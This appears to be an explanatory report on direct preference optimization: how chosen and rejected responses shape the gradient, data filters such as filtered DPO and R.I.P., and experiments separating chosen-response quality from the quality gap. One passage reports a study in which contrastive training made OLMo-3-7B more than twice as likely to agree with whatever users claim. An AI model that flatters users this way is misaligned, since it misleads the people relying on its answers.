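# Chosen-Response Quality and Chosen–Rejected Contrast in Preference Training

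## What does DPO take from each half of a preference pair?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, a chosen response, which a human rater or another model preferred, and a rejected response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the multi-stage procedure developers then used to turn text predictors into assistants. DPO became popular, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 among the models that used it or a close variant. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) still describes a DPO stage for both of its models.

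The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) argues that open-ended writing rarely has a single best answer, so preference pairs let a model learn relative quality, whereas a lone example only gives it something to copy. That may be right, but DPO may also mostly copy the chosen response indirectly. In that case, the rejected responses contribute almost nothing, and developers should put their effort into better chosen ones. DPO's formulas narrow this question down but don't settle it.

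### From imitation to comparison

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is tiny, so people work with its logarithm. In this report, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, $y_c$ is the chosen response, and $y_r$ is the rejected one.

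Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is plain imitation. Applied to the chosen responses, it minimizes

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

averaged over the dataset. The only way to lower this loss is to make the chosen responses more probable. The formula has no term for a response the model should avoid, and a clumsy sentence in the chosen response is as much a target as a good one.

RLHF uses comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses as human raters would. This training uses the Bradley–Terry assumption that the probability of a rater preferring one response to another is $\sigma$(first score − second score), where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far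 from the original model.

DPO drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the penalized problem has an exact solution, in which the score of a response equals $\beta$ times the log of how much more probable the response has become since training began, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two responses to one prompt the constant cancels. So the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the scores. Write

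$$g(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

for the gain of a response, the change in its log-probability since training began. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, which is usually one that has already been through SFT. The loss for one pair is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]$$

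The quantity $m$ is the margin: how far the chosen response has gained on the rejected one since the start, scaled by $\beta$.

The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference. With a small $\beta$, the probabilities must move a long way before the margin becomes large, so training keeps changing them. The model barely moves when $\beta$ is large, as Lambert puts it in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default, and so did the developers of Index SLM three years later.

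### The pull, the push and the weight they share

What the two responses contribute is easier to see in the gradient, the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest. Training steps the opposite way. For one pair,

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta w\, \nabla_\theta\, g(y_c) + \beta w\, \nabla_\theta\, g(y_r), \qquad w = \sigma(-m)$$

Because the reference model is frozen, the gradient of $g(y)$ is the gradient of the trained model's log-probability for $y$. The $y_c$ term pushes the model towards the chosen response and equals the SFT gradient multiplied by $\beta w$. The $y_r$ term has the same form with the opposite sign, so it pushes the model away from the rejected response. Both terms have the same weight $w$, which lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the margin grows.

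In an invented example with $\beta = 0.1$, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −40, so the worse answer starts out more likely.

| Moment in training | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −42 | −40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Early | −41 | −40.5 | +1 | −0.5 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
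| Late | −38 | −56 | +4 | −16 | 2.0 | 0.12 |
| Late, another route | −45 | −63 | −3 | −23 | 2.0 | 0.12 |

At the start of training, the trained model and the reference are identical, so every pair has a margin of zero and a weight of one half. The pull toward the chosen response is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 times the SFT gradient, and the push away from the rejected response has the same weight. In the late row, the margin is 0.1 × (4 + 16) = 2, so the pair's weight is σ(−2), or about 0.12, roughly a quarter of its initial value. If updates from other pairs had instead lowered the margin to −1, the weight would have risen to 0.73.

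Early in training, the rejected response is still more probable than the chosen one (a log-probability of −40.5 against −41), but the weight has already begun to fall because it depends on how each response's probability has changed relative to the reference model. The table's last two rows have the same margin, so they have the same loss and weight, even though in one of them the chosen response has become less probable than it was at the start. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It does not lower the loss in SFT on the chosen responses, which falls only when those responses become more probable.

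The weight also fades slowly. At this $\beta$, a margin of 2 requires a relative gain of 20 units of log-probability, which multiplies the odds between the two responses by nearly half a billion. Over a 200-token answer, that is only a tenth of a unit per token. The weight is necessary, because when Rafailov and colleagues removed it and kept only the pull toward the chosen response and the push away from the rejected one, the model's text degenerated.

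Chosen and rejected responses share a weight in DPO's gradient, but they don't necessarily have equal effects. *SGDPO* (2025) treats the loss as a function of each response's probability ratio, rather than its logarithm (the ratio is the response's probability under the trained model divided by that under the reference model). If the chosen response has doubled in probability and the rejected one has halved, the loss is four times as steep in the rejected ratio as in the chosen one. This imbalance grows as training succeeds, so on this view the push away from the rejected response dominates.

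Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same gradient but focus on the effect of raising the chosen response's probability. They argue that lowering the probability of a good response labeled rejected does little harm, since the model has plenty of other good answers available. But raising the probability of a poor response labeled chosen leaves less for better answers, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one. This is compatible with the earlier argument, which concerns how fast each response's probability changes rather than the effects of those changes. Neither argument is enough to determine which half of the dataset deserves more care.

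### Quality, gap and contrast

That practical question requires some way of measuring the responses. The absolute quality of a response is how good it is by itself, as scored by a reward model or by a judge model. The quality gap of a pair (some papers call it the delta) is a subtraction:

gap = chosen score − rejected score

Three quantities, then, but fixing any two of them fixes the third. Here are four pairs on a scale from 1 to 5:

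| Pair | Chosen score | Rejected score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 over 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 over 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 over 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 over 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

No experiment can vary chosen quality, rejected quality or the gap between them alone, because the gap is the difference between the other two. Suppose an experimenter keeps the rejected responses at a quality of 1 and improves the chosen ones from 2 to 3 to 5. If the trained model gets better, the cause could be the higher chosen quality or the wider gap, which grew from 1 to 2 to 4. Comparing pairs rated 5 and 4 with pairs rated 2 and 1 keeps the gap constant, but both chosen and rejected quality change. Comparing pairs rated 5 and 4 with pairs rated 5 and 1 keeps chosen quality constant, but the gap changes only because rejected quality does.

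The DPO loss uses none of these scores. It takes two texts and a label, and, as Lambert's book points out, standard DPO treats every pair equally, regardless of how strong the preference was. A pair scored 5 and 1 and a pair scored 5 and 4 both start with a weight of one half. The score gap can affect training only through the texts, by way of what the better response does that the worse one doesn't and how consistently that difference recurs across the dataset.

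A reward model learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues prove in a lemma. Preference data alone therefore cannot show that a response scored 3 on one prompt is better than a response scored 2 on another. Average scores can still be compared between datasets built on the same prompts, because the unknown constants are the same in both. In part of *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) build such datasets by using a 27-billion-parameter reward model to sort five responses to each prompt from best to worst, then drawing the datasets they compare from those tiers.

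Contrast is the part of the training signal that exists only because a rejected response is present. It consists of the push term in the gradient and the rejected response's influence on the weight. The gap is a number describing the data, and a wide gap doesn't guarantee useful contrast. Random gibberish in the rejected slot would make the gap about as wide as it can be, yet Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, found that gibberish adds little beyond further training on the chosen responses, presumably because the model could already tell sense from gibberish.

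### Three tests of whether contrast teaches

The push term is always there in the arithmetic. Whether it teaches anything that imitation would not is an empirical matter, and researchers have looked for three kinds of result:

1. DPO beats SFT on the same chosen responses.
2. The trained model surpasses the quality of those responses.
3. Changing only the rejected responses, or reversing the labels, changes the result.

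The most direct approach is to compare DPO with SFT on the same chosen responses, as Rafailov and colleagues did with a baseline they called Preferred-FT. More recently, *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trained models to reconstruct a system's hidden reasoning from its final answers, using the same genuine reasoning traces as SFT targets and as the chosen responses in DPO pairs. Student models trained on the DPO reconstructions scored 2.4 to 16.7 percentage points higher on all five benchmarks than those trained on the SFT reconstructions.

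A win of this kind could come from something other than the rejected responses, because DPO and SFT also differ in other ways. DPO holds the model to a reference and gives less weight to pairs the model already orders correctly, while ordinary SFT does neither and may damage the model more. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) addresses this objection unusually well, though only for one narrow ability. The experimenters inserted a vector representing a concept, such as bread, into a model's internal activations and asked the model whether it detected anything. The score was the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points. DPO on 5,000 pairs scored +14.4, and SFT on the chosen responses scored −13.5. Adding a penalty for drift to SFT didn't help (−15.6), and removing the reference model from DPO lowered its score only slightly (+12.8), so anchoring to a reference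 can't explain the difference between DPO and SFT.

A result where DPO does worse is just as easy to misread. In code completion, where a model must fill a hole in the middle of a file and then stop, *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) reports that SFT on the chosen responses matched the best contrastive method, while DPO collapsed on the same pairs. It attributes the collapse partly to DPO encouraging outputs that ran past the hole. One loss therefore failed on a length-sensitive task, but the rejected responses may still have held useful information.

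Surpassing the chosen responses seems to be stronger evidence that a model learned from contrast, since a perfect imitator would only equal them. Rafailov and colleagues reported such a result in dialogue, where a GPT-4 judge preferred DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen ones. But a model that was already better than its training data will probably still be better afterwards, whatever the training did. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets a stricter standard: the chosen responses must be no better than the model's current output, SFT on them must fail to help, and preference training must still produce a gain. The SFT condition matters because imitation can itself outdo its examples. A model that learns from many careless writers and then gives its most probable answer may avoid mistakes that each of them makes only occasionally. Failure to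 surpass the chosen responses is only weak evidence against contrast, which could speed up learning or make it more reliable without taking the model past its examples.

Changing only the rejected responses is the closest to a clean test of contrast, because the model still has the same chosen responses to imitate. Cai and colleagues kept the prompts, chosen responses, starting model and training budget the same, but replaced a 14-billion-parameter model's own wrong answers with wrong answers from a much smaller model. The larger model's average success rate on coding problems rose from 59.7% to 63.3%, so the rejected responses clearly mattered. But a difference between two sets of rejected responses could mean that one set did harm and the other did nothing, so the design also needs a run with further SFT on the chosen responses alone. If the swap makes no difference, both sets may already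 have supplied enough contrast.

Reversing the labels is a less precise test, because it also changes which response the model is trained towards. In the introspection experiment, reversal lowered the score to −21.8, so the direction of the preference mattered. Randomly shuffling the labels gave a score of +0.6, far below ordinary DPO but 12 points above the model's score of −11.5 before training. That is nearly half of DPO's total rise, even though the shuffled data contained no consistent preference. A model that gave the same reply every time would also score zero, so the 12 points may reflect fewer false alarms and no real detection. Either way, DPO's total rise overstates how much the model learned from the preference itself.

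Even when the rejected responses clearly have an effect, that effect doesn't show what the model learned from them. The label marks one response as better, but the two responses also differ in many other ways, such as length, tone, and which model wrote them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines an unwelcome case in which contrastive training on neutral pairs makes a model more inclined to agree with whatever the user claims. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, the rate of this agreement more than doubled during the DPO stage.

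## Does DPO improve when pairs with weak chosen responses are removed?

If DPO mostly teaches a model to copy the chosen responses, removing pairs with poor ones should improve the model, even though it leaves less data. Some developers already filter on that assumption. The helpfulness data in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* includes a pair only if a judge model scored the chosen response above 6 and the rejected one at least 2 points lower. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), which uses DPO to make models safer, sets the same two kinds of threshold. It argues that without a minimum standard for the chosen response, a pair may rank one harmful answer above another, and the model may learn to give the less harmful one. Because both recipes combine a minimum chosen score with a minimum gap, good results from them can't show which of the two helped.

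Morimura and colleagues proposed a filter that looks only at the chosen response, which makes it a better test.

### How filtered DPO works

The preparation is the same as for RLHF: SFT on example answers, then a reward model trained on the preference pairs. Filtered DPO then repeats four steps in every epoch (one pass through the data):

1. The current model writes one answer to each remaining prompt.
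2. The reward model scores that answer and the pair's chosen response.
3. If the model's answer scores higher, the pair leaves the dataset for good.
4. The model trains on the surviving pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

The filter's decision does not depend on the rejected response. The filter compares two scores for the same prompt, which avoids the comparisons across prompts that preference data cannot justify.

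The threshold is the quality of the model's own samples, so it rises as the model improves. Suppose each chosen response is the better of two samples from the starting model. A new sample from that model has a one-in-three chance of beating both, so a perfectly accurate filter would drop about a third of the pairs in the first epoch. If each chosen response is the best of 16 samples, the filter would drop about one pair in 17. Errors in the reward model push both fractions towards one half.

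The repeated draws make the filter even stricter. A chosen response at the model's median level has a 50% chance of passing the filter in each epoch, so only one such pair in 16 remains after four epochs. Filtered DPO therefore ends up training on chosen responses well above the model's level, although Geng and colleagues found that responses at the model's level can be enough.

### Is a weak chosen response worse than a good rejected one?

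Morimura and colleagues leave the rejected responses alone because they think the greater danger is a poor chosen response taking probability away from better answers. An appendix to their paper backs this up with a calculation. Let $s_c$ and $s_r$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. One small training step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\beta w\,(s_c - s_r)$$

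This changes the probability of any response $y$ by roughly $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ times the dot product of $\Delta\theta$ with that response's own gradient. Now assume that $s_c$ and $s_r$ have the same length $\|s\|$ and are at right angles, so that pushing on one response leaves the other alone. Then

$$\Delta\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) \approx \alpha\beta w\|s\|^2\,\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x), \qquad \Delta\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \approx -\alpha\beta w\|s\|^2\,\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$$

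DPO moves the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses equally far in opposite directions, so the chosen response's probability moves $\delta = \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$ times as far as the rejected one's. Morimura and colleagues say that $\delta$ generally rises above 1 during training and therefore conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters more.

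The invented example in the previous section shows how much this depends on timing. At the start, with log-probabilities of −42 and −40, $\delta$ is about 0.14, so the rejected response's probability moves seven times as far as the chosen one's. Late in training, at −38 and −56, $\delta$ is about 66 million, but by then the pair's weight has fallen to a quarter of its initial value.

A more basic problem is that the calculation concerns the probability of one exact text. A response with a log-probability of −38 has a probability of about 3 in 100 million billion, and even doubling that barely lowers the probability of other answers. A clumsy chosen response does harm only if training on it also makes other clumsy responses more likely. Likewise, making one good rejected response less likely may make others like it less likely. The calculation leaves out these effects on similar responses,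 so it cannot show that a good rejected response is harmless.

The right-angle assumption is also doubtful. Morimura and colleagues tested it by sampling 16 continuations of "Let's talk about" from GPT-2 large, an older 774-million-parameter model, and comparing the gradients for all 120 pairs. The gradients were similar in length and nearly at right angles. But continuations of such an open phrase can be about anything, whereas two answers to one question often share much of their content and wording. If the gradients really were at right angles, a small update on a pair would always raise the probability of its chosen response. Likelihood displacement, in which that probability falls, is hard to reconcile with this unless updates on other pairs cause it. Morimura and colleagues call their assumptions strong and ask for more experiments.

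### What the filter achieved

Their own experiments used Pythia, a family of small open models. For models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, they took prompts from a dataset called AlpacaFarm and generated the responses themselves. A separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for human raters, chose the preferred responses and later scored the trained models. There were three datasets:

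- In the low-quality set, the model wrote two answers to each prompt. The better one became the chosen response and the other the rejected one.
- In the high-quality set, the model wrote 16 answers. The best became the chosen response, and a random one of the other 15 became the rejected response.
- The mixed set took half its pairs from each, with no prompt in common.

With the 160-million-parameter model, DPO did worse on the mixed set than on the high-quality set. RLHF with a separate reward model did about equally well on both, although its overall scores were no better than DPO's. RLHF uses the pairs only to train the reward model, so the language model is not trained to copy the weak chosen responses. If the mixed set's comparisons had only been less informative, RLHF should have done worse on it too. The result suggests that DPO was copying the weak responses, though it comes from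 one very small model.

Averaged over five runs, the 1.4-billion-parameter model performed as well with filtered DPO on the mixed set as with ordinary DPO on the high-quality set. The filter's reward model had only 160 million parameters and was trained on the same mixed pairs, so filtered DPO used no extra preference data.

The filter helped the smaller model even on the low-quality set, where every chosen response came from the same best-of-two procedure. The improvement was 4.10%, with a standard error of 1.87 points. The effect is modest and a little over two standard errors from zero, but it is plausible because when both samples for a prompt are poor, the chosen response is poor too.

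Morimura and colleagues also tried a more cautious filter, which dropped a pair only if the model's answer beat the chosen response by some margin. This should protect good pairs from errors in the reward model and from an occasional lucky answer, and a larger share of the dropped pairs did have weak chosen responses. But the cautious filter also left more weak pairs in the data, and performance generally fell as the margin grew. A margin of zero worked best, which suggests that in this setting, keeping weak chosen responses hurt performance more than losing good ones.

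A more realistic test used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and the helpfulness and harmlessness sets of Anthropic's HH dialogues. A quarter of the pairs kept their original responses. For the rest, the SFT model wrote both responses and the gold reward model labeled them. The win rates below are against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Dialogues | Method | Gold reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
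| Helpful | DPO | 1.42 | 54.3% |
| Helpful | Filtered DPO | 1.94 | 62.8% |
| Harmless | DPO | 2.66 | 89.1% |
| Harmless | Filtered DPO | 3.20 | 94.4% |

Two human annotators, who did not know which model wrote each answer, preferred the filtered model's answers in 66% of their judgments on helpful prompts and 60% on harmless ones. There were only 50 prompts of each kind. When half the pairs kept their original responses, the gain in gold reward on the helpful dialogues shrank from 0.52 to 0.13. That makes sense if the filter works by removing weak responses, since there were fewer to remove. On the harmless dialogues the gain barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.49.

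### Better chosen responses or wider gaps?

Taking the best of 16 answers instead of the best of two does more than improve the chosen response. The average gold scores of the datasets show what else changed:

| Pairs | Chosen score | Rejected score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 160M model, best of 2 | −2.15 | −3.18 | 1.03 |
| AlpacaFarm, 160M model, best of 16 | −0.95 | −2.79 | 1.84 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.4B model, best of 2 | −0.24 | −1.48 | 1.24 |
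| AlpacaFarm, 1.4B model, best of 16 | 1.22 | −1.00 | 2.22 |
| HH helpful, model-written | −0.61 | −1.93 | 1.32 |
| HH helpful, original | −0.29 | −1.55 | 1.26 |
| HH harmless, model-written | −4.16 | −5.46 | 1.29 |
| HH harmless, original | −3.14 | −4.62 | 1.48 |

In AlpacaFarm, the gap between chosen and rejected responses is nearly 80% wider in the high-quality pairs for both model sizes. The rejected responses in those pairs are also better, because a random answer usually beats the worse of two. If DPO does better on the high-quality set, or after a filter removes low-quality pairs from the mixed set, the wider gap could be the reason. Pan and colleagues vary the chosen and rejected responses separately and find that chosen quality matters most.

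This objection is weaker for the helpful HH dialogues, where the original pairs have better chosen responses but a slightly smaller gap than the model-written ones. Replacing model-written pairs with original ones would therefore not widen the average gap, yet filtered DPO still did clearly better. The objection still partly applies, because within each kind the filter tends to remove pairs with low chosen scores, which probably have narrower gaps than average.

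The experiments also lack a run that drops the same number of pairs at random. Filtered DPO was allowed twice as many epochs, but its dataset kept shrinking, so it took fewer training steps in total than ordinary DPO. Some of its advantage could in principle come from training less. This is unlikely to explain all of the advantage, since the learning curves show filtered DPO staying ahead as training progressed.

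### Later filters on larger models

Pythia models were small even by 2024 standards, which Morimura and colleagues list as a limitation. More recent studies have filtered preference data for larger models, but none directly replicates their experiment.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, built the UltraMix dataset from five public preference datasets. They kept pairs with well-written prompts that were not very easy, and in which a reward model also scored the chosen response higher. They then dropped the 25% of remaining pairs with the lowest chosen scores in each general dataset, and the lowest 80% in a code-only dataset. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 pairs, to which they added back 20,000, mainly to restore math, code and instruction following.

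The final dataset is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five sources. Yet it raised average scores across 14 benchmarks by 1.1 to 2.5 points on all eight models tested, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the average rose from 53.96 to 56.04.

Djuhera and colleagues removed weak chosen responses as one step in this recipe and never tested that step alone. One comparison among their results suggests that it contributed little. When they removed from TuluDPO only the pairs in which the reward model scored the rejected response higher, Llama's average rose to 54.94 and Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 59.56 to 60.48. The 170,000-pair version of UltraMix, which added the prompt filters, the cut on chosen scores and pairs from the other datasets, averaged 54.16 for Llama and 60.48 for Qwen. The extra steps therefore brought no visible benefit until the researchers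 restored the missing kinds of task. The cut on chosen scores could still have helped if something else in the mixture did harm.

The evidence was clearer for removing mislabeled pairs, in which the rejected response is better than the chosen one. In four of the five datasets, the reward model scored the rejected response higher in 20–30% of pairs, and removing such pairs improved the average score for every dataset on both Llama and Qwen. But the chosen response in a mislabeled pair may still be good.

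In *R.I.P.*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) got larger gains with nearly the opposite of filtered DPO. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences, keeps a prompt if the *rejected* response is relatively good and long and the gap between the chosen and rejected responses is small. It sets no threshold for the chosen response. They sampled 64 answers to each of 20,000 real user prompts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and paired the best answer with the worst. With each cutoff set at the median, 4,538 prompts met all three criteria. Their main measure was length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 (LC-AE2), a judged win rate on open-ended prompts, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. Filtering raised it from 48.4% to 57.8%. With Llama 3.3 70B, the same filter raised it from 54.3% to 67.7%.

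Yu and colleagues also tried each filter separately and used a reward model to score the results on held-out prompts. These are the best results for each:

| Filter | Score | Gain over no filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1831 | – |
| High chosen score | 0.1841 | 0.0010 |
| Small gap | 0.1854 | 0.0024 |
| Long rejected response | 0.1859 | 0.0029 |
| High rejected score | 0.1880 | 0.0049 |
| Full method | 0.1898 | 0.0067 |

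Filtering on the rejected score helped nearly five times as much as filtering on the chosen score. Keeping only the half of prompts with the widest gaps made the model worse than no filtering (0.1799), which is some evidence against recipes that require a minimum gap.

Djuhera and colleagues report that their own dataset beats R.I.P., but the comparison is unreliable because they describe R.I.P. as favoring large gaps and filter accordingly, when it favors small ones. An appendix table in *R.I.P.* prints the inequality backwards in places, which may explain the confusion. When Djuhera and colleagues kept only the pairs with the widest gaps in another dataset, HelpSteer3, average scores fell by 1.08 points on Llama and 0.67 on Qwen, which supports Yu and colleagues.

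Yu and colleagues argue in R.I.P. that a terrible worst answer is a sign of a bad prompt, so the gain from filtering on rejected responses does not necessarily mean that they matter more than chosen ones. Some of the prompts were fragments of stories or code with no clear request. GPT-4 rated about 32% of the unfiltered prompts as low quality, compared with 8% after the filter on rejected scores and none after the full method. When the researchers kept all the prompts and only replaced the worst answer with a somewhat better one, LC-AE2 stayed at 48.2%, so better rejected responses alone did not produce the gain. Having less data does not explain the gain either, because a filtered set of 20,000 prompts scored 58.5%.

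R.I.P. also provides weaker evidence about weak chosen responses than its table suggests, because its dataset had too few of them for removal to help much. Each chosen response was already the best of 64 samples from the model being trained. By the earlier reasoning, a new sample from the same model would beat it only about once in 65 tries, so filtered DPO would have removed hardly any pairs at the start of training.

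That explanation doesn't apply to HelpSteer2, the other dataset Yu and colleagues used. Each prompt there has only two responses, written by various models and rated by people, so weak chosen responses should be much more common. Yet filtering on the chosen response's rating raised the held-out score only from 0.1458 to 0.1465, while filtering on the rejected response raised it to 0.1480 when done by rating and 0.1513 when done by length. But these filters compare ratings across different prompts, so they may drop a useful example whose chosen response was rated low because the prompt was hard. Filtered DPO compares responses to the same prompt, which none of these larger-model studies tried.

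## Which matters more when chosen quality and the gap are varied separately?

Filtering changes both the prompts and the responses a model trains on. Pan and colleagues avoided this by keeping the prompts the same and changing only how they paired the responses. They conclude that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and only slightly on the gap. Their numbers support this well for open-ended conversation and less well for other tasks.

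### Five tiers of responses

The starting model was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with SFT but not DPO. Its SFT data is public, so the researchers could exclude prompts that appeared in it. They used 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a crowdsourced collection of conversations, and 41,633 from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with responses from many models. They added responses from Mistral models. Their reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, sorted the responses into five tiers: best, high, medium, low and worst.

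On UltraFeedback, the average scores of these tiers were −0.93, −3.22, −4.18, −4.90 and −8.54. A response that scores one unit higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred to it.

Pan and colleagues trained a model on each of seven combinations of tiers, for two epochs with β = 0.1, and averaged every result over three runs. Before DPO, the model's LC-AE2 score was 12.7.

| Chosen over rejected | UltraFeedback gap | UltraFeedback LC-AE2 | Open Assistant gap | Open Assistant LC-AE2 |
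|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low over worst | 3.64 | 25.8 | 1.02 | 15.2 |
| Medium over worst | 4.36 | 26.7 | 2.71 | 17.0 |
| High over worst | 5.32 | 30.9 | 3.23 | 17.4 |
| Best over worst | 7.61 | 36.5 | 5.03 | 20.9 |
| Best over low | 3.97 | 34.5 | 4.01 | 19.2 |
| Best over medium | 3.25 | 34.2 | 2.32 | 19.3 |
| Best over high | 2.29 | 33.6 | 1.80 | 19.6 |

Improving the chosen responses, with the worst response always rejected, raised LC-AE2 on UltraFeedback from 25.8 to 36.5. Making the rejected responses worse, with the best response always chosen, raised it only from 33.6 to 36.5.

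The first of these comparisons doesn't isolate chosen quality, because the gap also more than doubled. But a wide gap can't be the main cause of the improvement. On UltraFeedback, "best over high" scores 2.7 points higher than "high over worst", with less than half the gap. On Open Assistant, it scores 2.2 points higher.

Pan and colleagues say that performance shows no steady trend as the rejected responses change, which is true of Open Assistant but not of UltraFeedback. On UltraFeedback, scores on LC-AE2 and two of the other four benchmarks rise at every step as the rejected responses get worse, though the effect is small.

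In the table's first row, pairs from the two lowest tiers of UltraFeedback took the model from 12.7 to 25.8. Upgrading the chosen responses from low to best then added 10.7 points, so more than half of the total gain did not require good chosen responses, at least by this reward model's standards. The low-tier pairs also beat the "best over worst" pairs from Open Assistant (20.9), which have a higher average chosen score and a wider gap. Scores from different prompts aren't strictly comparable, but UltraFeedback has nine times as many prompts, which may matter more than a tier or two of quality.

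### Crossing quality with gap

In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues built four datasets from UltraFeedback's original responses, one for each combination of high or low chosen quality with a wide or narrow gap. They then made two more by pairing the chosen responses of one dataset with the rejected responses of another.

| Dataset | Chosen score | Rejected score | Gap | LC-AE2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
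| A: high quality, wide gap | −2.98 | −6.53 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| B: low quality, wide gap | −5.15 | −8.61 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| C: high quality, narrow gap | −3.56 | −4.90 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| D: low quality, narrow gap | −6.59 | −8.08 | 1.49 | 21.3 |
| E: chosen from A, rejected from C | −2.98 | −4.90 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| F: chosen from C, rejected from D | −3.56 | −8.08 | 4.51 | 29.2 |

They read these results in three ways:

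- With a nearly constant gap, higher quality adds 8.7 points if the gap is wide (B to A) and 7.1 if it is narrow (D to C).
- With roughly constant chosen quality, a wider gap adds 4.6 points for the high-quality pairs (C to A) and 3.0 for the low-quality ones (D to B).
- With identical chosen responses, a wider gap adds only 1.4 points (E to A) or 0.8 points (C to F).

The first reading attributes the effect to chosen quality, but both the chosen and rejected responses improve in these comparisons. The average rejected score rises by 2.08 from B to A and by 3.18 from D to C.

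In the second reading, chosen quality varies too. The chosen responses in A score 0.58 higher than those in C, and those in B score 1.44 higher than those in D. In that low-quality comparison, nearly three-quarters of the wider gap comes from better chosen responses and the rest from worse rejected ones.

Datasets E and F separate these changes, because each shares its rejected responses with one dataset and its chosen responses with another. Moving from C to E improves only the chosen responses and raises LC-AE2 from 28.4 to 31.6. Moving from E to A then worsens only the rejected responses and raises it to 33.0. Better chosen responses therefore account for 3.2 of the 4.6 points attributed to the gap in the second reading.

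The 7.1-point difference between D and C can also be split into two steps, through F. Better chosen responses raise the score from 21.3 to 29.2, and better rejected responses then lower it to 28.4. The effect of chosen quality is therefore slightly larger than the constant-gap comparison suggests, because that comparison also includes the loss from better rejected responses.

### Points per unit of quality

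The changes in reward score differ in size, so the fair comparison is the gain in LC-AE2 for each unit of reward score:

| Change | Datasets | Size of change | LC-AE2 gain | Gain per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves better, same gap | B to A | 2.17 | 8.7 | 4.0 |
| Both halves better, same gap | D to C | 3.03 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Chosen better, same rejected | C to E | 0.58 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| Chosen better, same rejected | D to F | 3.03 | 7.9 | 2.6 |
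| Rejected worse, same chosen | E to A | 1.62 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Rejected worse, same chosen | C to F | 3.17 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A simple model uses all six results at once. Let $q_c$ and $q_r$ be the average chosen and rejected scores, and suppose the LC-AE2 score $W$ changes in proportion to each:

$$W \approx k + a\,q_c + b\,q_r$$

An ordinary least-squares fit gives $a \approx 3.1$ and $b \approx -0.1$, each with a standard error of about 0.5. The score therefore rises by about 3 points per unit of chosen quality, while the effect of rejected quality is indistinguishable from zero. These estimates are rough because the model fits three constants to only six results. Geng and colleagues built a grid of 21 datasets for a similar purpose. The tier experiment gives similar values for UltraFeedback, at 2.7 points per unit of chosen quality and −0.5 per unit of rejected quality.

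Writing the gap as $d = q_c - q_r$ turns the same model into

$$W \approx k + (a + b)\,q_c - b\,d$$

In this form, the effect of widening the gap depends on which responses change. If the chosen responses stay the same and the rejected ones get worse, the gain per unit of gap is $-b$, or about 0.1 points. The gain is $a$, or about 3.1 points, if the chosen responses get better and the rejected ones stay the same. A developer who widens the gap by finding better chosen responses will therefore see a large improvement and may wrongly attribute it to the contrast.

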